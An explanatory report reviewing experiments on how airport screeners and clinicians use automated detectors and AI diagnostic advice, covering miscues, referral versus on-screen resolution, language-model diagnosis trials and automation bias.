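An explosives detector can also raise a false alarm on a bag that contains a knife. The frame then surrounds something harmless, and the knife is elsewhere in the image. Researchers call this a *miscue*. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied how miscues affect the search for weapons. They tested 112 screeners at one airport and analysed data from 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection and six with incomplete data.

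Every screener judged 534 images with the help of a simulated detector that had a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate. The groups differed only in which bags set off the 32 false alarms. In one group, all were harmless bags. In another, all contained a gun or a knife, and in a third, half were harmless and half contained a weapon of this kind.

Detection of knives was about 8 percentage points lower with miscues. Detection of guns, which are larger and more alike in shape, fell less. Screeners in all three groups detected 90–93% of the bombs, which were complete and had visible parts. The machine detected 75%, and screeners found most of those it missed. On-screen resolution therefore worked well for the threat the detector was built to find, as long as the bomb was recognizable.

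The 8-point loss for knives appears to be an average over all 32 knives each screener saw. Only 16 of those images had a miscue in the second group and only 8 in the third, yet the third group found no more knives than the second. If a misplaced frame harmed only the search of its own image, the third group should have lost about half as much. The researchers suggest that inconsistent errors are harder to adapt to. In the second group, a frame around something harmless always meant that there was a weapon elsewhere, so screeners could learn to keep looking. In the third group, there was often no weapon at all. The third group's larger-than-expected loss could also be due to chance. If the researchers' explanation is right, the problem is worse at real checkpoints than in either group, because a false alarm there almost never coincides with a weapon, so screeners don't learn to look for one.

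Huegli and colleagues advise airports to send every bag with an explosives alarm to a secondary search, and to still have screeners inspect the images. This inspection matters because a test for traces of explosive won't reveal a knife, and the detector misses some bombs that a person can see.

In CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), two of the researchers gave the milder advice to instruct screeners to inspect the whole image whenever there is an alarm. That would be cheaper, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt it would be enough. The screeners still missed more knives, even though they knew from the start that an alarm could be a miscue and had practised on 66 images with feedback after each one.

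Screeners' trust in the detector averaged about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every group, even though some groups acted on its false alarms more often than others. In the 2022 experiment, trust scores also did not correlate significantly with how often screeners followed the machine. An airport that surveys its staff about whether they trust a new detector will therefore learn little about how they respond to its alarms.

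### Can screeners learn to use the advice?

If screeners could get better at judging alarms, an airport could search few bags without missing more prohibited items. Explaining the machine to screeners has not achieved this so far. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items. Those given detailed information did better on a test of facts about the software, but they were no better at explaining its correct and incorrect suggestions on actual images, and they did not trust it more.

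Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tested a related idea on 120 psychology students who searched images for guns and knives. Half of the students read an explanation of why the detector sometimes mistakes a harmless object for a weapon. They took longer over each image than the other students but found no more weapons.

Staufer and colleagues suggest that screeners may need to practise with the software and discuss examples of its decisions. That is plausible, but screeners in the 2022 experiment also practised with feedback before the main task, and they still cancelled about half of the true alarms. However, they practised on only 56 images, which is not much compared with months on the job.

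Better images look more promising. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes an experiment in which 51 screeners of checked bags judged 256 images, half of them with a bomb. Screeners who could rotate and slice a three-dimensional image did better than those who saw the same bags from two fixed angles at the same image quality. Image detail matters because screeners can't tell which alarms to cancel if the image doesn't show which ones are false. Three-dimensional images may help less with bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator to find from another angle.

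All of these experiments recorded screeners' answers but not where they looked, which would help to explain both miscues and missed bombs. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment to find out whether screeners search less carefully when software marks guns and knives for them. It has promised to release the results once it has analysed the data.

### What referral costs

In an invented example comparing the two procedures, a machine flags 80% of hard-to-recognise explosives and 20% of harmless bags. When screeners resolve its alarms, they uphold half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones. Among bags without an alarm, they catch 40% of the explosives and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless bags.

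| | Explosives sent to a search | Harmless bags sent to a search |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen resolution | 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 48% | 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 4.4% |
| Automatic referral | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 88% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 22.4% |

The bags without an alarm add the same amount to both rows, so they don't affect the difference. Referral raises the detection rate by the machine's hit rate times the share of true alarms that screeners would have cancelled, here 0.80 × 0.50, or 40 percentage points. It also raises the share of harmless bags searched by the false alarm rate times the share of false alarms that screeners would have cancelled, 0.20 × 0.90, or 18 points. If screeners upheld every true alarm, referral would only add searches. It therefore helps much more with bare explosives, where screeners cancel more of the true alarms, than with complete bombs.

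At 900 trays an hour, the 18-point difference means about 200 searches instead of 40. CASRA calls a 20% search rate impractical. But the number of extra searches depends almost entirely on the machine's false alarm rate. If that rate fell to 5%, staff would open 7.85% of harmless bags under referral, or about 71 an hour. CASRA cites computer simulations in which checkpoints could send 5% of bags to a second check without extra staff. It also reports that airports and manufacturers say CT-based detectors could soon reach a 5% false alarm rate.

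A manufacturer could also reach 5% by raising the alarm threshold, as with the second machine in the 2020 experiment, but that would lower the hit rate too. If the hit rate were 60% and screeners still caught 40% of the explosives in unflagged bags, they would find 76% of all explosives under referral, still far more than under resolution with the better detector.

The rates from the 2022 experiment show a similar pattern. They imply that screeners who resolved the machine's alarms found about 39% of the bombs in packed bags and flagged about 3% of harmless bags. If every alarm had led to a search and screeners had treated the other bags the same way, the figures would have been about 80% and 12%.

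It is harder to judge whether the extra detections justify the extra searches, because real bombs are so rare. If one bag in a million contained an explosive, the machine in the example would cause about 450,000 extra searches for each additional explosive found. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would cause about 112,000. An airport can't determine from detection experiments how many extra searches are worth doing to find one more bomb.

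All of these figures count a threat as found once its bag is sent to the search table. Officers there could also miss a bomb inside a laptop. If they found only 80% of what reached them, the example's 48% and 88% would fall to 38% and 70%. Under referral, they would also search long runs of harmless bags and might grow careless, so the cry-wolf effect may just move from the monitor to the search table. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

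### When the machine clears bags

Unlike Hättenschwiler's experiment, Zhou's subway experiment used "automated decision" to mean hiding the images that the machine judged safe. The study had only 18 participants, all graduate students, with six at each of three levels of machine accuracy (70%, 80% and 90% of judgements correct). Zhou left the hidden-image condition out of the accuracy comparison because participants who see only some of the images face a different task. The study's evidence on letting the machine clear images therefore consists of trust ratings and interviews.

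When the machine was 70% accurate, participants called the hidden images unacceptable. It would have hidden 9 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. At 90% accuracy, it would have hidden 3 of the 30 and left participants 66 fewer images to check, and they rated this condition highest. The pattern makes sense, but only one of the 15 comparisons of trust ratings was statistically significant. With that many tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time.

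Zhou measured accuracy in the two conditions where the machine only advised. With plain "Danger" and "Safe" labels, participants did better than the machine alone, but their advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% to 11% as the machine improved. With two extra labels for uncertain cases, participants who had the most accurate machine scored a d′ of 1.87, against 2.56 for the machine alone. These results are consistent with people adding less accuracy as machines improve, and sometimes even reducing it. They are weak evidence by themselves, particularly because Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the machine, which biases the comparison in favour of people.

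The experiments with professional screeners allow a rough estimate of how much detection would fall under clearance, where nobody looks at the images the machine leaves unmarked. In the 2025 experiment, the detector marked 75% of the bombs, and screeners who saw every image found 90–93%. Under clearance, they could have found at most 75%, a loss of at least 15 points. For bombs inside electronics in packed bags, screeners caught only 18% of the quarter that the machine missed, so clearance would have lowered detection by less than 5 points. Clearance does the most harm where people are good at the task, which is the opposite of the pattern for referral.

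If the machine had decided every case in the packed bags, it would have found 75% of the bombs. With screeners checking its alarms, the two together found about 39%. Detection fell because screeners could cancel alarms, though their checks of the remaining bags helped a little. So the best division of labour in that experiment would have been to let every alarm stand and have screeners check only the bags the machine hadn't flagged.

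Data from actual inspection work are scarce. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, compared people and software on 33,819 images from one inspection site. Of 8,627 bags that should have been rejected, people wrongly cleared 840 (9.7%) and the software 339 (3.9%). But the software also wrongly rejected far more harmless bags, so it may have missed fewer only because its threshold for rejecting a bag was lower. A single expert's judgement served as the correct answer for every image.

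Huang and colleagues propose two ways of combining the verdicts of people and software, a "reject-priority" strategy for sites with strict security and a "clear-priority" one for heavy traffic. By their counts, the software missed 339 bags and people missed 840. The pair would therefore miss at most 339 if either could reject a bag, and at least 840 if both had to reject it.

### From the simulator to the checkpoint

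Targets are far more common in these experiments than at an airport. They made up 12.5% of the images in the 2022 experiment, 24% in the 2025 experiment and 30% in Zhou's. At checkpoints they make up about 2–4%, and almost all of those are projected images or covert tests. Researchers need the higher rates to get enough data from an hour of someone's time. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they become more inclined to judge a bag harmless.

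This probably makes on-screen resolution look better in the laboratory than it is. Screeners who expect to find almost nothing will cancel more true alarms, while under referral those alarms lead to a search regardless of what screeners expect. Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more damage in real work. There may be a bias in the other direction, because cancelling a true alarm in a simulator has no consequences and screeners may be more careful when a real aircraft is waiting.

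The simulated machines are another weakness. They imitate detectors that X-ray a bag from a few fixed angles, which raise more false alarms than CT scanners. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, experts placed the red frames by hand, so they determined which bombs the machine would miss and how much its errors would overlap with the screeners'. The estimates for unmarked bombs depend directly on those choices.

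The finding that screeners cancel many true alarms on targets they can't recognise is better supported. Studies in 2018, 2020 and 2022 found it with different simulated detectors and different kinds of hidden explosive, although the same group of researchers ran all three. Airports already run covert tests with simulated explosives, so they could check the finding by comparing results from lanes that resolve alarms on screen with those from lanes that refer every alarm.

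## Does AI advice make doctors' diagnoses more accurate?

Doctors usually diagnose somewhat more accurately with an AI's advice than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than they are, doctors who use it tend to do worse than the AI alone. Similarly, airport screeners who could cancel a detector's alarms found fewer bombs than the detector did. In a large trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model's warnings improved the diagnoses clinicians recorded, but the trial did not show that patients fared better.

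### Computer-aided detection

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved *computer-aided detection*, software that advises radiologists by marking areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA requires radiologists to review the images before they see the marks, so the software prompts them to look again.

Early results were good. The same review describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists on their own found 41 of 49 lesions and the software found 40. The software's marks raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, the same gain as finding all eight lesions the radiologists had missed. The share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

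Clinics bought the software quickly. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. By 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had it, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

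Ordinary practice turned out differently from the early studies. Researchers followed 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002, and seven of them adopted the software during that time. These are the results at those seven:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

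d′ is about 2.1 in both columns. The software seems to have lowered the radiologists' threshold for recalling a woman without making them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but it could still be real, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at these facilities after the change.

A later study, from 2011, found that the software lowered specificity and did not improve sensitivity. Several other groups, including Lehman and colleagues, found that it did not improve accuracy, although it was costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One possible reason is that a radiologist who dismisses 97 of every 100 marks still has to recognise the few that matter, and the software gives little help with that.

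### When the doctor has to judge the adviser

A doctor who uses an AI has to know which opinion to trust when the two differ. Suppose ten patients might have pneumonia, and the doctor alone would diagnose six of them correctly, while the AI alone would diagnose eight correctly.

| Case | Doctor alone | AI | What the doctor does with the advice | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Overrides it | Right |
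| 2–6 | Right | Right | Agrees | Right |
| 7–8 | Wrong | Right | Overrides it | Wrong |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Follows it | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Agrees | Wrong |

Together they get seven right, one more than the doctor alone and one fewer than the AI alone. The pair's score is always the AI's score plus the right overrides minus the wrong ones, which here is 8 + 1 − 2 = 7. To beat the eight they would score by always following the AI's advice, the doctor has to spot the one disagreement in four where the AI is wrong, using the same judgement that was wrong in the other three.

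*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how well 46 physicians judged when to follow a language model's advice. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and theirs was wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when theirs was right and the model's was wrong. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

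Those rates show roughly when a pair can beat its better member. Compared with the AI alone, the pair loses about 0.36 of a correct answer on each case that only the AI gets right and gains about 0.65 on each case that only the doctor gets right. So the pair beats the AI only if there are more than about 55 cases that only the doctor gets right for every 100 that only the AI gets right. By the same arithmetic, it beats the doctor if there are fewer than about 180. A doctor and an AI that are about equally good and make different mistakes can therefore do better together than either alone. In the ten-case example, the ratio was 33 to 100, too low for the pair to beat the AI.

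### Evidence from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the evidence is mostly about AI that advises. The paper reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

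Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size (g) of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, with a g of 0.46, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. People and the AI together classified photographs of birds more accurately (90%) than people alone (81%) or the AI alone (73%). At spotting fake hotel reviews, the two together (69%) did better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%).

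Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But the same pattern could arise if people mostly keep their own answers, because they would lose little accuracy when they are more accurate than the AI, but a lot when the AI is more accurate.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two scores tends to be inflated by chance. The experiments also varied enormously, and many participants were students or online workers with no relevant expertise, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular clinic would fare. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better alone is more useful, and it counts against advisory systems as AI improves.

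Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to tell whether that works better.

### What radiologists do with a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how experts make mistakes. In the study, 227 radiologists read past chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each abnormality added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

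The AI agreed with this panel more closely than 78% of the participants did. Seeing its output brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, and an ideal combination of their readings and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

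The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also became less accurate when, without the AI, they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

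log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count as evidence only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for themselves, so they gave the AI far too little weight. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. By itself, it would have reduced the benefit of the advice but could not have made anyone's diagnoses less accurate.

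The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the right answer is still 40%. But because 40% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist ends up at about 53%, which could be enough to order an unnecessary follow-up.

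The researchers calculate that if radiologists can't correct these errors, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. That result depends on an algorithm from 2019 and on treating a panel's opinion as the correct answer. The participants had also seen only 50 worked examples of the AI's output beforehand, and they might have learned more from months of use.

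Radiologists' responses to AI advice change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines more than 100,000 real scans from a hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged at first and 12% by the second year, although some individuals still rejected half. They may have learned when the software was right, or simply stopped challenging its findings. Patient mortality did not change, but scan volume rose by 16% without slowing diagnosis, so the clearer benefit was in the number of scans radiologists could handle.

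### Language models and written cases

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

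Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

GPT-4's 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it. Its estimated lead over physicians working without it was 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. Still, most of the physicians who used GPT-4 could evidently have gotten better answers from it than the ones they wrote down. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

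*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, followed up on that failure with a version of GPT-4 that had built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. Some clinicians got the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others got it afterwards. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another trial by Goh's group, covered decisions about a patient's care rather than diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, bone and joint specialists diagnosed the same cases before and after seeing suggestions from a newer model. None of these studies involved live patients.

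| Study | Participants | Model | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | GPT-4 | Usual reference sources | No significant gain |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 92 physicians | GPT-4 | Usual reference sources | Higher scores, but more time |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Clinicians | GPT-4 set up to collaborate | Usual reference sources | Higher scores, whether the AI's opinion came first or second |
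| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | 42 physicians | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same physicians before advice | From 42% to 69% correct for mid-career physicians, and from 59% to 83% for senior ones |

The gains are largest for rare diseases, which makes sense because few specialists have seen many such patients. The study had no group that looked at each case a second time without advice, so part of the improvement could come from the second look.

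Other recent results are less impressive. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the EU for medical diagnosis. The model shortened the time per case but did not improve accuracy. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a model's ordinary written advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians did better on average with a language model than without one, though the effects varied widely and publication bias may have inflated them.

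The early finding that access to a language model doesn't help doctors has not held up as a general rule. The finding that the model alone does at least as well as a doctor using it has held up better. According to *AI Consilium*, neither the management trial nor the trial by Everett and colleagues showed that physicians with the AI did better than the AI alone, even though the latter was designed for collaboration.

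Better models may not solve this. They give doctors better advice, but they also leave fewer cases that only the doctor gets right, which are the only cases where a doctor can improve on the model. If a model is right in four out of five disagreements, physicians who accept and resist advice at the rates measured above will make the final diagnoses less accurate than the model's alone.

The evidence that training would help is weak. In the 2024 trial, physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, but the interval ran from −7 to 16, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Making the advice more convincing can also lead doctors to accept it when it is wrong. In the study of 46 physicians, a supporting citation raised the share who adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%, but it cut the share who resisted wrong advice from 92% to 35%.

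### From written cases to real patients

One objection to all of the language-model studies so far is that written cases favour the AI, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings matter and typed them up. Goh and colleagues make this point themselves, and warn against reading their result as support for letting a model diagnose without a physician.

A 2026 study in *Science* partly answers this question. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on standard cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. According to M3 Global Research, the model's answers across the tasks included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, more often than the physicians' answers did. Real charts are messier than teaching cases, so the model's advantage does not depend entirely on tidy summaries.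 But a doctor or nurse had collected the information in those charts.

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship instead of a physician's degree. Penda's first language-model adviser gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

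The second version, AI Consult, checks the notes in the background each time the clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can still reject its advice. Penda considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

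Korom and colleagues, who include Penda and OpenAI staff, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits in the AI group had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% in the other group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

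In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both groups used the same electronic records. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025, and the main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

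Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the AI could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused about one. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

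The notes improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group (1.28 to 2.36). The figure for the treatment plan was 1.71. Since AI Consult comments on notes, some of this improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. The groups did not differ detectably, for instance, in correct use of antibiotics or in diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children.

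Clinicians also left much of the good advice unused, even in live care. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so they must have faulted many clinicians who followed only part of the advice.

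The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, and it is hard to see how it could have had one. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with leading her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The software could check her reasoning, but it depended on her to listen to the child's chest and type in what she heard. In a clinic like this, the model's high scores on written cases overstate what it could do without a clinician. This objection to having the AI work alone is weaker in radiology, where the AI and the doctor start from the same image.

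Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, and think that clinics with lower standards than Penda's might gain more from AI advice. Testing these predictions by counting hospital admissions and deaths will be hard because both are rare. Only 31 of the patients in the main analysis were admitted or died, and detecting a modest difference would take a trial of more than 100,000 people.

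## When do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

Doctors sometimes give up a correct diagnosis because an AI disagrees, and sometimes reject advice that would have corrected a wrong one. Some studies have found both mistakes. Experienced doctors are harder to mislead, but wrong advice still lowers their accuracy. Of the remedies researchers have tried, independently checking the advice is better supported by evidence than explaining it or requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis before seeing it.

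### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what you actually do, and it doesn't always match your trust. A doctor may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or doubt its answer but accept it because checking would take too long.

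*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Airport screeners' trust ratings were also a poor guide to their behaviour.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

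Trust in an AI is well placed when people rely on it more in the cases where it is more accurate. Relying on it at the right average rate isn't enough. If a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80 of them and the doctor about the other 20, a doctor who follows the AI 80 times looks perfectly calibrated. But if the doctor picks those 80 cases at random, the final diagnosis will be right for only about 64 + 4 = 68 patients, compared with 80 if the doctor always followed the AI.

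### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers usually study trust in AI advice by planting errors in it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the grades. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. Among the most experienced, it was 37 points lower.

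*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But the experiment had no readings without suggestions, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians what was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If clinicians received a mix of these two kinds of prediction, the advice would improve their accuracy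 overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased.

AI errors can mislead doctors even after they have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included this training. All of them could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, and that group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't prevent the drop in scores.

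Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a commercial AI product's own mistakes affected people reading mammograms. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

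With the software's marks in view, the readers recalled fewer of the healthy women it had flagged, and their specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the software, they would have recalled more of these women. One possible reason is that the software marked anything it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and a low score next to a mark can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it on their own, but only two did so when they could see the marks. The readers may also have been less inclined to recall women in general in the second round. No group read the images twice without AI, so the study can't rule this out.

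Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections, but where the readers looked may matter more than how often. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Spending less time on the rest of the breast would make them less accurate when the cancer is there.

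| Study | Clinicians | Accuracy with sound advice | With wrong or biased advice | With no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 27 in all | 79.7% | 19.8% | Not measured |
| The same, moderately experienced | | 81.3% | 24.8% | Not measured |
| The same, very experienced | | 82.3% | 45.5% | Not measured |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | 75.9% | 61.7% | 73.0% |
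| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) | Not measured |
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 10 | Does not apply | 39% | 71% |

### How much of the harm comes from the advice?

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently, because hard cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same mistake in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for physicians who never saw the suggestion, which the software generated in the background. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Studies that count every match with wrong advice as automation bias will overstate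 it.

The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an Italian study in which researchers changed 30% of an AI's grades for 200 mammograms by one category. When six breast radiologists graded an image and then saw an altered grade, they gave up a correct first reading for it 34% of the time, or in about 10% of all readings done in this order. By contrast, the AI in a trial on lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assessments. Twelve of those errors misled pathologists, or about one in every 440 assessments.

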